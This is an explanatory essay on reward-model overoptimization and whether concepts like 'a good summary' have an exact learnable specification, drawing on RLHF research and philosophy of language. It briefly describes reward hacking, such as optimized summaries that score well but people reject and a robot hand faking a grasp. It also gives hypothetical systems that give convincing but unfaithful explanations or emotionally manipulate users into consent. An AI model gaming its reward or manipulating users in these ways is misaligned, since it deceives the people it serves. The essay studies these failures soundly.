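# Breakdown Under Optimization Pressure as a Test of Whether a Learned Specification Captured the Intended Meaning

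## The question, and what each answer predicts

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down exactly what they want from an output. Instead, they collect people's judgements, fit a function to them, and train the system to score highly on that function. The function's scores mostly match people's judgements on ordinary outputs, but optimizing hard enough for high scores produces outputs that score very well and that people consider bad. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and AI researchers have seen it many times. It is much less clear what this shows about the word the developers started from, such as "helpful" or "good". There may be an exact function for the word that the developers failed to find because they had too little data or bad data, or there may be no such function.

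### A model trained to write good summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this pattern while training language models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) that would convey the post to somebody who could read only the summary.

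The *intended concept* is what the researchers meant by "a good summary". They tried to put it into words in their instructions to the labelers, the people they hired to judge summaries. The instructions list essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier qualities. The researchers add that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions", and that labelers will learn to do this through practice and feedback. So from the start, the written version of the concept did not fully specify how to judge a summary when two good qualities conflict.

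The labelers read posts and said which of two summaries was better, and the researchers released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. To data of this kind they fitted a *reward model*: a language model with an extra output that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. The usual link between such numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give as

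P(A preferred to B, given x) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 0 means an even chance, a difference of 1 means people choose A about 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means they choose A about 95% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the r that makes the labelers' actual choices most probable. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on differences between scores. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other summaries.

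A reward model is one kind of *learned specification*, a function that developers fit to human or machine judgements and then use as the goal of training or selection. A *judge* does the same job, but it is a language model that developers prompt to score outputs, with or without a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. Stiennon and colleagues gave their human labelers something close to a rubric, a guide for scoring summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary with any claim absent from the post could get at most 5 for accuracy. A language model prompted with that guide, with weights added to the four scores, would be a judge with a rubric.

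Once there is a score, a developer can select for it, and *optimization pressure* is how hard the selection pushes. The simplest method is *best-of-n*: draw n summaries from the model, score them all, keep the one with the highest score. To express how far this moves the outputs from where they began, researchers use the KL divergence. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The standard formula for best-of-n is

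KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512, so eight times as many samples adds only about two nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL, not its exact value. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is close to the true KL when every output is improbable and n is not too large, which is probably typical for a summary of thirty or forty tokens.

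The summarizer's developers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the model itself to make high-scoring summaries more likely. They added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL than best-of-n does to reach the same result. KL, measured in nats, can therefore be used to compare two runs of the same method, but not a reinforcement learning run with a best-of-n run.

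The summarizer did well under moderate optimization pressure. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate. The researchers also optimized against an earlier version of the reward model with increasing force, and had labelers compare the results at each level with the human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and at the strongest levels the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

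The *proxy score* is the reward model's score, which is being optimized. The *reference score* is the labelers' preference rate, used to check whether quality really rose. *Overoptimization* is when the proxy score keeps rising while the reference score falls, and the *breaking point* is the pressure at which the reference score peaks. Later experiments traced the curve in much finer detail by replacing the human labelers with a *gold reward model*, a large fixed model whose scores are treated as the truth.

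### Three explanations of a breakdown

The *missing-data explanation* says that such a score breaks because, although a fixed function captures "a good summary", the learned one goes wrong where it had too little data. Stiennon and colleagues interpreted their own result this way, noting that their reward model had limited capacity and had seen a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes optimization as repeatedly querying the score in regions that the preference data hardly constrain. Liu and colleagues point out that average accuracy offers little protection against this, because the error that matters is the one on whichever output the optimizer picks.

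The summarizer's length bias is a small example of this. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Since people could usually see the improvement, the fault is probably in how the model learned from the labels, and the result doesn't suggest that "good" lacks a definition.

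The *faulty-source explanation* also holds that a fixed function captures the concept, but it attributes the breakdown to systematic errors in the judgements. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the score as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the score that comes from q. Collecting more of the same judgements gives a better estimate of the whole mixture, including s. Stiennon and colleagues report this problem in an earlier project on training language models from human feedback, whose summaries the labelers considered good and the researchers considered fairly poor. Gao and colleagues likewise distinguish the mismatch between reward model and labels, which they studied, from the mismatch between labels and human intent, which they did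 not. Their example of the second is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

The *no-fixed-function explanation* is that no single unchanging function of the output and its context gives the right verdict in every case, so the learned specification has nothing exact to approximate. One comparison from the summary project shows what such a case might look like. A woman planning her wedding writes that she dreads shopping for dresses. Her mother left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law is coming along, and she fears that she will cry and cause offence. She also has trouble with her bridal party. Summary A mentions both worries but also says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite expresses. Summary B mentions only the crying and the offence, which is accurate but leaves out much of the post. Four labelers chose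 A and three chose B. On this explanation, no fixed weighting of accuracy against coverage, and no more sophisticated formula, gives the right verdict both here and in every other case.

A 4–3 vote does not establish that. The researchers picked the example by hand from ten contested ones to illustrate the trade-off, and three labelers making mistakes because they were tired would produce the same count. The explanations can also each be true of different outputs from the same system. Most failures under heavy optimization might come from too little data, while the remaining cases have no right answer.

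The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. If a function exists, the developers should collect more or better data. If none does, further labelling will not help with the contested cases, and the developers should leave those to a person.

### What "fixed function" excludes

Taken loosely, the third explanation is trivially false. If the inputs may include the person who judges, the date, and everything that person has ever seen, then no two judgements share the same inputs, and one could list every verdict in an enormous table with one line per judgement. That table is a function, and it can include the verdicts of the four who chose A, the three who chose B, and any of them who later change their minds.

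Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the choice of inputs. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) treats the roll of a fair die as irreducibly uncertain as long as nobody gathers further variables, but the outcome would become deterministic if one could measure every relevant physical quantity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's ignorance and can be reduced with more information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for a learner with the best possible model. Two classes of objects that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once the learner has a second.

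The no-fixed-function claim is therefore meaningful only for a stated list of inputs. For the summarizer, a short list would be the post, the summary and the written instructions. A longer one might add who will read the summary and why. It is quite possible that no function of the short list is right in every case but some function of the longer list is.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the verdicts but never reaches the reward model. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. No function of question and answer alone serves both high- and low-income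 customers, but a function that also takes income as an input does. Similarly, a developer who retrains a reward model every month has in effect one function that takes the month as an input.

The enormous table also fails for a more practical reason. Each line stays blank until somebody asks the person concerned, so nobody can train a system on the table. A sensible list contains only things that a developer could record before the verdict is known. The function must also return a verdict. If it returns "57% of labelers would choose A", it may describe the labelers perfectly without settling which summary is better.

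### Five observations that could tell the explanations apart

All three explanations predict a breakdown under enough pressure. They differ on what will happen if the developers then change the data, question people about the optimized outputs, or give the learned specification more information.

| Observation | Missing data | Faulty source | No fixed function of the listed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
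| Developers add more data of the same kind | The breaking point keeps moving to higher pressure | It moves at first, then stops | It moves at first, then stops |
| Developers add better-sourced data | Little gain beyond that from equally many ordinary labels | The breaking point moves clearly | It moves as plain errors disappear, then stops |
| Informed people judge the optimized outputs | They agree that the outputs are bad | They agree, though the original raters may have approved | They agree on gross failures and split on other outputs |
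| The same people judge again later | They keep their verdicts, apart from slips | They keep their considered verdicts; hurried mistakes may repeat too | They may stay split, or change verdicts with nothing on the list having changed |
| Developers add an input, such as who is asked | No repair, and the fit may worsen until the data catch up | Repair only if the input marks where the errors come from | Repair if the list lacked that input; the claim then fails for the longer list |

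More data of the same kind helps at first under any of the explanations, because every reward model starts out with some errors caused by too little data. The improvement continues only if missing data is the problem, not if labelers really disagree. Suppose four-sevenths of all possible labelers favour summary A of the wedding post. The fitted difference in score then settles at log(4/3), about 0.29. Ten thousand more votes would make the estimate more precise, but the optimizer would still choose A every time.

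In practice, it is hard to tell slow improvement from none. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised their reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, ten times the data would raise accuracy by less than four points, and a developer might well conclude, wrongly, that it had stopped improving. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much optimization the reward model can withstand before it breaks down.

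*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers listed the exploits that a system had found during training, built new training data against them, and fitted a new reward model. The reference score again rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, and most of the exploits were new. This is evidence against the idea that one round of repairs is enough. It is weaker evidence against the missing-data explanation, because fixing the known exploits in a badly under-sampled space should leave the unknown ones available.

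"Better-sourced" has to mean more than less noisy. Stiennon and colleagues could raise their labels' agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the most common answer of three labelers. Such a vote removes random slips, which makes each label more useful under the missing-data explanation too, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all three labelers share. To test for a faulty source, developers have to change the conditions under which labelers judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, recommends fact-checking and expert labels where raters tend to prefer fluent wrong answers.

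Asking informed people about the optimized outputs seems to be the most direct test, but it can't distinguish between the explanations when the outputs are garbled. If heavy optimization produces garbled text, everyone will call it bad whichever explanation is right, so their agreement shows only that the learned specification was wrong about garbled text. The informative outputs are those that remain fluent and score well but that a fair number of careful readers object to.

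The summary project measured how often careful readers agree, though on ordinary outputs. Two researchers agreed on 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. That suggests that most disagreement about summaries comes from readers missing things, and it is evidence for some sort of function. But the researchers were colleagues working towards a common standard, and discussion between colleagues can create agreement as well as uncover it.

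Asking the same people the same question again separates firm verdicts from wavering ones, but it usually will not reveal a systematic mistake, because people tend to repeat it. The measurement also has to track individuals. To guard against drift in their labelers' standards, Stiennon and colleagues repeatedly inserted comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, and the share preferring one source stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the average was stable, but the share could also stay constant if many labelers changed their minds in opposite directions.

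Adding an input is the most direct test of the no-fixed-function claim. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classification, states that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, while more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average and can increase epistemic uncertainty. So if the only problem was epistemic uncertainty, a new input spreads the same data over more distinctions and may make the fit worse for a while. If the labelers in the wedding case differ in a stable way, adding a record of who is judging should fix the poor fit.

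The Bradley–Terry score alone does not show that such a repair is available. It is 0.29 whether four labelers always choose A and three always choose B, or all seven waver and choose A four times in seven. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and claims that an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones. That seems too strong, since with enough votes on a pair, unanimity produces a much larger gap in score. But the model certainly loses the information about which people are on which side. Siththaranjan and colleagues recover part of the information by estimating a spread of possible scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some raters were told to prefer helpful and honest answers and others to prefer answers that did not go along with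 harmful requests. The method detected that the data mixed two aims, although it was not given the instruction behind each label.

### A worked example with invented figures

The following figures are invented. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.30 that no fixed function of some agreed list of inputs captures the concept. Suppose a learned specification breaks down under strong optimization with probability 0.99 if no such function exists and 0.95 if one does. The second figure is nearly as high as the first because developers must still learn an existing function from finite and imperfect data, and a strong optimizer will find the places where they got it wrong. Now the specification breaks down. By Bayes' rule the probability that no function exists becomes

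(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.297 / 0.962 ≈ 0.31.

The breakdown has changed the observer's probability by one percentage point. If the specification had survived, the probability would have fallen to about 0.08 on the same figures. Survival would therefore be quite informative, but on these assumptions it almost never happens.

Then a second observation arrives. Informed raters discuss the optimized outputs at length and stay split. Let this have probability 0.6 if no function exists and 0.1 if one does, and assume that the breakdown and the split are independent once it is settled whether a function exists. The probability becomes

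(0.309 × 0.6) / (0.309 × 0.6 + 0.691 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73.

If the raters had come to agree instead, it would have fallen to about 0.17.

Nearly all the change in probability comes from the ratio of 0.6 to 0.1, which is open to dispute. Someone who thinks raters often stay split out of stubbornness, or because neither side has read the post properly, might replace the 0.1 with 0.3 and would end at 0.47. Someone who accepts the 0.1 but starts from a prior of 0.10 would end at 0.41. Both would still have learned far more from the raters than from the breakdown.

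## Philosophical arguments about which concepts have an exact form

The worked example started from an invented probability of 0.30 that no fixed function captures the concept. Two people who agree about every experiment may still start from very different probabilities, depending on what they think words like "good" and "helpful" stand for. Some alignment researchers expect important concepts to have an exact mathematical form that somebody will eventually find, so they would start with a low probability. Several philosophers have argued that many ordinary concepts have no such form, and anyone they convince should start with a much higher one.

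### A definition that no adversary can exploit

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues for exact forms in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He begins with the plan of having people label things as good or bad and training an AI system to pursue the good ones, which he considers obviously inadequate. People will label some bad things "good", and the system may learn a goal that matches the labels only in situations like those it trained on. Neither error matters much until the optimization becomes strong. He compares this to a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight instead.

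Some measures hold up no matter how hard somebody optimizes against them. Wentworth gives an example from information security. Engineers designing a secure device don't want its radio emissions to reveal its internal signals, so they ensure the two have zero correlation. An adversary still recovers information using fourth-order statistics, which pick up patterns that correlation misses. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information between the emissions and the signals, no adversary can learn anything about the signals from the emissions.

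A toy case shows the difference. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the device emit Y = X². The correlation is zero, because the cases X = −1 and X = 1 cancel out. But anybody who receives Y = 0 knows that X = 0. The mutual information, summed over all pairs of values, is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

which comes to about 0.64 nats here. It is zero only if p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair, which means that receiving Y leaves the probabilities of X exactly where they were. Anything an adversary calculates from Y is then equally uninformative about X, however clever the calculation.

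Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its "True Name" if it keeps working as intended under heavy optimization. On this view, a breakdown means the formalization is unfinished. Zero correlation failed because it was the wrong definition of "no leak", and a better one was available. He expects a True Name to appear in many different instances of the concept. The real test is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect. In reply to a reader, he gave the example of physical force, where people trust the modern definition largely because force so reliably equals mass times acceleration.

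One success shows that some concepts have an exact form, but it doesn't show that "a good summary" has one. Wentworth himself speaks of the True Name of human values "insofar as such a thing exists", and he would also accept a "pointer" from which a system could work the values out. He adds that competitive markets and reputations solved the nail problem long before anybody had good mathematical theories of either. That example arguably shows that an exact form isn't always needed, since buyers reject useless nails one purchase at a time and nobody had to write down the function for a good nail. Producers can optimize very hard without disaster as long as somebody keeps judging what they make.

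If "a good summary" has a True Name, informed people should mostly agree about the optimized outputs after looking carefully, and better-sourced data should keep raising the breaking point. The claim would be weakened if careful raters stayed split, or if the same people kept changing their considered verdicts when none of the listed inputs had changed. A breakdown alone doesn't count against it, since Wentworth expects every unfinished definition to break.

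### Carnap on replacing a vague concept

Wentworth's engineers did what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), called *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one. He said a good replacement should be similar enough to the old concept to take its place in most cases, have exact rules of use, be fruitful (support many general laws or theorems), and be as simple as the other criteria allow. One of his examples is "fish". Zoologists replaced the everyday concept, which had once covered whales, with a narrower one that excludes them and supports far more generalizations.

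Carnap thought an explication could only be more or less satisfactory, not strictly right or wrong, because the old concept is too inexact to check it against. If he was right, "True Name" is a slightly misleading phrase, because two good explications of "a good summary" might disagree about the wedding post, and a developer would choose between them for convenience.

Agreement in most cases is also too weak a requirement for a score that developers will optimize, because strong optimization selects the exceptions. Zoologists lost little by disagreeing with sailors about whether whales are fish. When people dislike a summary that scores very well, somebody has to decide whether the score is wrong or, as with whales, improves on ordinary usage. Presumably nobody thought the reward model provided a better definition of "good" when labelers came to dislike the heavily optimized summaries.

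### Objections from Wentworth's readers

One reader agreed with most of the post but thought that robustness under pressure is a consequence of having the right definition, not what makes it right. Wentworth accepted this, though he thought robustness might still be a sufficient condition. On either view, a breakdown under pressure refutes the formula that broke but doesn't show whether a better one exists. Survival would show that the developers had found the right definition if robustness is sufficient, but it proves little if robustness is only a consequence.

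Another reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information in a real device. Physical components always influence each other slightly, and estimates from a finite sample can be wrong. For example, if two fair, independent coins are each flipped three times and both come up heads, heads, tails, the mutual information in that sample is 0.64 nats, although the true value is zero.

Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems come from bad generalization, and that approximation is harmless. Suppose the proxy score û is within ε of the true value u for every possible output. Then the output with the highest û has a true value at most 2ε below the best available. The worst case occurs when the score is ε too high for the chosen output and ε too low for the best one. If a score is never off by more than 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, the chosen output is at most 0.6 points worse than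 the best one, even under unlimited optimization. Optimization can do serious damage only if the score is badly wrong somewhere, typically far from the outputs that people checked.

This seems right, and it means that a score could survive without being perfect. But it assumes that u exists. If the wedding post has no right verdict, u has no value for that post, so û cannot be within ε of u there.

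Another reader rejected the choice between getting alignment by luck and finding True Names. This reader argued that what developers need depends on an unknown quantity, roughly how strongly more capable systems tend to resist correction. If it is zero, developers need nothing special. At intermediate values they need better methods of oversight, and they need True Names only at the extreme. The need for exactness would then be a matter of degree. For example, a company that only keeps the best of eight summaries needs a score that stays reliable under somewhat stronger selection than that, and it could do without an exact definition of a good summary even if one exists.

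Zero mutual information between the radio signal and the secret doesn't rule out a leak either. Let K be one bit of a secret key, and let E be a random bit, independent of K, that anyone can read off the device's electricity use. The radio emits R = 1 if K and E differ and R = 0 if they are the same. Neither R nor E alone carries any information about K, but together they determine it. The device therefore meets Wentworth's definition but still leaks K to an adversary who can also read the electricity meter.

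A natural repair is to require zero mutual information between the key and everything the adversary can observe, taken together. Wentworth could say that this is one more step in the same direction. But the repaired formula is exact only once the list of what the adversary can observe is complete, and the mathematics doesn't determine what belongs on that list. The difficulty is now in compiling it, since engineers may not have thought of the vibrations and magnetic coupling between components that another reader mentioned.

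### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, argued in 1945 that words describing the world always have gaps of this sort. Suppose an animal looks and purrs like a cat, and an observer says it is one. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The rules for using the word "cat" don't determine whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Waismann called this *open texture*. He reasoned, as Margalit summarizes in *Open Texture*, that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage all of them.

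Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. People can make "tall" less vague by agreeing on a height, but however many rules they add for "cat", an animal could always turn up that the rules don't cover. Waismann exempted mathematical terms from open texture. The lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely, and no later discovery can add to the description. This limits what the radio example shows, because although "mutual information" is a mathematical term with no open texture, "everything the adversary can observe" is an empirical phrase that does have it.

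Heavy optimization tends to produce strange cases. For example, a summarizer might learn to write in dense abbreviations that only another language model can expand. Its summaries would be short, accurate and complete. The 2020 instructions described a reader who had only the summary, and probably nobody writing them asked whether that reader had to be human. Developers can settle this case by adding the reader to the list of inputs, but on Waismann's view another case will arise that the longer list doesn't settle.

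Ben-Yami criticizes Waismann for not properly separating semantic points from epistemic ones, which is a serious problem for arguments that use open texture against fixed functions. People can't foresee every case because their knowledge is limited, and this doesn't show that a word's meaning leaves some cases undecided. For example, the definition of "prime number" covers numbers nobody has thought of. If "a good summary" worked the same way, unforeseen outputs would still have right verdicts, and developers would just need to collect them, as the missing-data explanation predicts.

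A better example for Waismann's side is "mother". For most of history, the woman who supplied the egg was also the woman who gave birth. Reproductive medicine made it possible for these to be different women, and a third may rear the child. People could easily have described this distinction a thousand years ago. But the word does not seem to have already determined which woman is the real mother, and legislators had to choose a rule.

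Open texture and missing data both predict that new failures will keep appearing after each repair, but they predict different reactions from people. People who understand the concept should recognize a new output as good or bad without much trouble if the concept already covers it, but hesitate or disagree if the concept is open there, and then perhaps settle on a convention. If informed people kept agreeing about kinds of output they had never seen before, that would count against open texture, at least for the summaries in question. The labelers had no apparent difficulty preferring the human-written summaries to the most heavily optimized ones.

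### Values without a common measure

Isaiah Berlin held, without relying on strange cases, that basic values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy often have no common measure, so some conflicts between them can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this to machine learning. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes must be either ranked or tied. If the values themselves have no such ranking, the function must get something wrong. Spizzirri takes Berlin to mean that no correct weights for these values exist, not just that nobody has found them yet.

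The assumption in dispute is common. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out four theses about preferences and observes that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. One of the four is that a system serving several people should maximize the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. Theorems show that combining different people's rankings is difficult, but Berlin's point applies even to a single person who cares about two things.

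Philosophers such as Joseph Raz have proposed a test to distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. Suppose a careful reader of the wedding post can't say which of summaries A and B is better. If they are equally good, then a slightly better version of A, such as one without a clumsy phrase, should beat B. If the reader agrees that this new version, A+, is better than A but still can't rank it against B, no numerical score fits the reader's judgements. It would need r(A) = r(B), r(A+) > r(A) and r(A+) = r(B), which is impossible. The test isn't decisive, because a reader with coarse perception would give the same answers. Someone who can't feel a difference of five grams can find one weight heavier than another but be unable to tell either from a third, even though weight has a scale.

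One response is to keep several scores separate instead of adding them up. The system then keeps every output that no other output beats on all the scores. Spizzirri regards this as a real improvement that only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually produce one output. To choose it, the system will have to use an implicit weighting, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person.

Picking arbitrarily seems fairly harmless for a summarizer. If neither A nor B is better, a system that returns either one has made no mistake that more labelling could correct. Incommensurability therefore explains the 4–3 vote much better than it explains overoptimization. It predicts that people will stay divided over the good outputs once the plainly bad ones are gone, but it gives no reason to expect strong optimization to produce summaries that nearly everyone rejects. If informed people came to agree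 about the good outputs after discussion, or if a small improvement to one reliably decided which they preferred, that would count against applying Berlin's claim to summaries.

### Definitions that agree until the extremes

People might also learn slightly different concepts for the same word from ordinary cases. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) starts from surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when the question is about positive emotion, and African countries when it is about meaning. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child who learns the word from such examples doesn't learn how to weigh satisfaction against emotion. Two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and still disagree about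 whether a satisfied Finn is happier than a cheerful Costa Rican, and nothing they learned would settle which of them is right.

Optimization makes this worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose the accuracy and coverage of summaries are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. One reader weights them 0.7 and 0.3, and another weights them 0.3 and 0.7. Their overall scores have a correlation of 0.98, and they disagree about which summary is better in only 6% of randomly chosen pairs. But an optimizer discards any summary that another beats on both qualities. In any pair of the remaining summaries, the more accurate one has less coverage, and the readers disagree whenever the smaller of the differences in accuracy and coverage is more than 3/7 of the larger. Disagreements that were rare in the training data can therefore become common among the summaries the optimizer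 keeps.

In this example, both readers would at least be pleased with either finalist, just as the person with the strongest arm also has a strong grip. Alexander thinks the disagreement is worse in morality. Most moral systems approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor, but some utilitarians might rank a universe converted into blissful nervous tissue first, while a religious believer would find it abominable. He compares the systems to train lines that share a track for a while and end in different cities.

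*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* claims that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated across the whole range, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. If so, people who define happiness differently should disagree about ordinary lives too, and happiness is a poor example of a concept whose definitions agree except at the extremes. But the general point requires only some concept whose ingredients usually go together, as accuracy and coverage may well do in summaries.

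Whether Alexander's argument supports the no-fixed-function explanation depends on the list of inputs. If one reader always favours accuracy and another always favours coverage, adding the reader as an input should repair the fit, as adding income would for the admissions chatbot. That repair would confirm the divergence but refute the stronger claim that no function of the longer list exists. Alexander's own case is harder. He wants outcomes that satisfy all his moral intuitions at once, and he finds an outcome repugnant if it satisfies one perfectly but violates another. Recording him as the judge doesn't determine how a system should handle such an outcome.

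Alexander adds that this is only a problem for people who, like him, think that morality has to do with our conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts can say that one way of extending the concept to extreme cases is correct. That reply is much less plausible for "a good summary", because it is hard to see what the facts would be apart from what people want summaries for. If informed people agreed on a single weighting in extreme cases, that would count against Alexander's view, especially if they had learned the word in different ways.

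### Correct usage without a final authority

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, uses correct English as his main example. Native speakers make mistakes and can usually recognize them, but they can't state all the rules. So grammar books, typical usage and speakers' approval are all evidence of what is correct, but none of them fully defines it. Almost everyone still learns from this evidence. Demski calls this sort of correctness *normativity* and thinks the word "should" works in much the same way.

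For a reward model, this means that ratings are evidence whose meaning may need revising. Suppose developers discover that tired labelers favour long summaries. They could train a second model to work out what a rating indicates, but that model would need its own feedback, which the developers might also have misunderstood. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski concludes that there is no perfectly good loss function (the formula that measures how wrong a learner is) at any level. He proposes a system that represents this uncertainty explicitly and keeps learning at all the levels together.

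This differs from the claim that no right answer exists, though the two are easy to confuse. Demski says that observers could tell if a system used language better than the people it learned from, which makes sense only if there is a standard beyond those people's current behaviour. When a reader suggested that the problem comes from languages changing over time, Demski answered that it would remain even if English usage froze today. His argument is mainly about what anyone can treat as a final authority, so it fits the faulty-source explanation at least as well as the no-fixed-function one.

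His own first design shows how hard it is to leave everything open to revision. The system selects its own scoring rules, and also the rules for selecting those. But he thinks its most significant flaw is that somebody has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the system, and the method of translation is permanently fixed. Like monthly retraining, the design is still a single function that takes the record of feedback as one of its inputs. If the same labelers kept their considered verdicts year after year, and further questions about how to interpret those verdicts changed nothing, there would be little reason to want more levels for that task.

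### Whether failures come from closing the specification

Spizzirri argues that when preference learning fails, the cause is structural and better data will not cure it. The argument combines three premises.

The *is–ought gap* is David Hume's observation that no set of facts by itself implies what ought to be done. A labeler who chooses summary A over B may be expressing a firm conviction or a whim, or may have misread one of the summaries, and the recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri infers that more choices can't remove the ambiguity. Even if so, developers can ask the labeler for reasons and supply the missing "ought" by stating what the summaries are for. The premise is also compatible with there being a right answer that the data don't reveal. Spizzirri concedes that if there are objective moral facts, the problem becomes one of estimation.

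The premise of *value pluralism* is Berlin's. The remaining premise, which Spizzirri calls the *extended frame problem*, is that a fixed encoding of values will fit badly with situations the system itself creates. For example, once millions of people use AI to write, it matters ethically whether a person or a machine wrote a text, a question that hardly came up when developers encoded "honesty". Spizzirri thinks new ratings don't help enough because people give them in the old vocabulary.

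Each of these difficulties has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies interfere with one another, and that this creates the trap. Richer data about people's choices would help with the is–ought gap, but the data contain conflicts between values that have no common measure. Keeping several objectives would help with pluralism, but the objectives change meaning as the system operates. Spizzirri claims to have proved only that the known remedies fail, not that every possible remedy does.

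In Spizzirri's account, a specification becomes a trap when the process it governs can no longer revise it. Spizzirri counts a system as closed if both its objective and the concepts through which it interprets values are fixed. Monthly retraining doesn't make such a system open, because the system still optimizes a fixed target between updates. An open system would continuously revise its concepts through its dealings with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a system is possible, and that "open specification" may turn out to be a placeholder for a solution.

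Spizzirri's account of overoptimization is the weakest part of the argument. Spizzirri describes reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what people wanted, as an instance of the extended frame problem, because the optimizer finds outputs that the reward model never trained on. That is exactly what the missing-data explanation describes. The labelers who rejected the over-optimized summaries were applying their original idea of a good summary to different summaries.

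Spizzirri's two main examples are meant to show concepts that actually change. In the first, developers train a system to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, so "transparency" now has two meanings. In the second, developers train an assistant to get users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. The assistant builds emotional rapport, and users approve things they would otherwise have refused. According to Spizzirri, the distinctions between these meanings did not exist when the developers encoded the values.

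But people drew both distinctions long before there were language models. People commonly recognize that a person can give a plausible reason that wasn't the real one. English courts have for centuries used the doctrine of undue influence to set aside gifts and contracts obtained by abusing another person's trust. A fuller specification could have said that explanations must be faithful and that approval doesn't count if the assistant manipulated the user into giving it. Either condition would have been difficult to measure, but that is a problem with the data and the labelers' access to the facts.

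The example of "mother" shows that a concept can be incomplete even if somebody could have drawn the relevant distinction earlier. It matters whether the people concerned already had a verdict. If the developers had been asked in advance whether a convincing but false account of its reasoning would make a system transparent, they would almost certainly have said no. "Consent" is less clear. A good doctor also earns a patient's trust, and patients then agree to things they would have refused from a stranger. Many thoughtful people probably couldn't yet say how much an assistant may rely on trust it has cultivated, so Spizzirri may have found a case here that the old concept doesn't decide.

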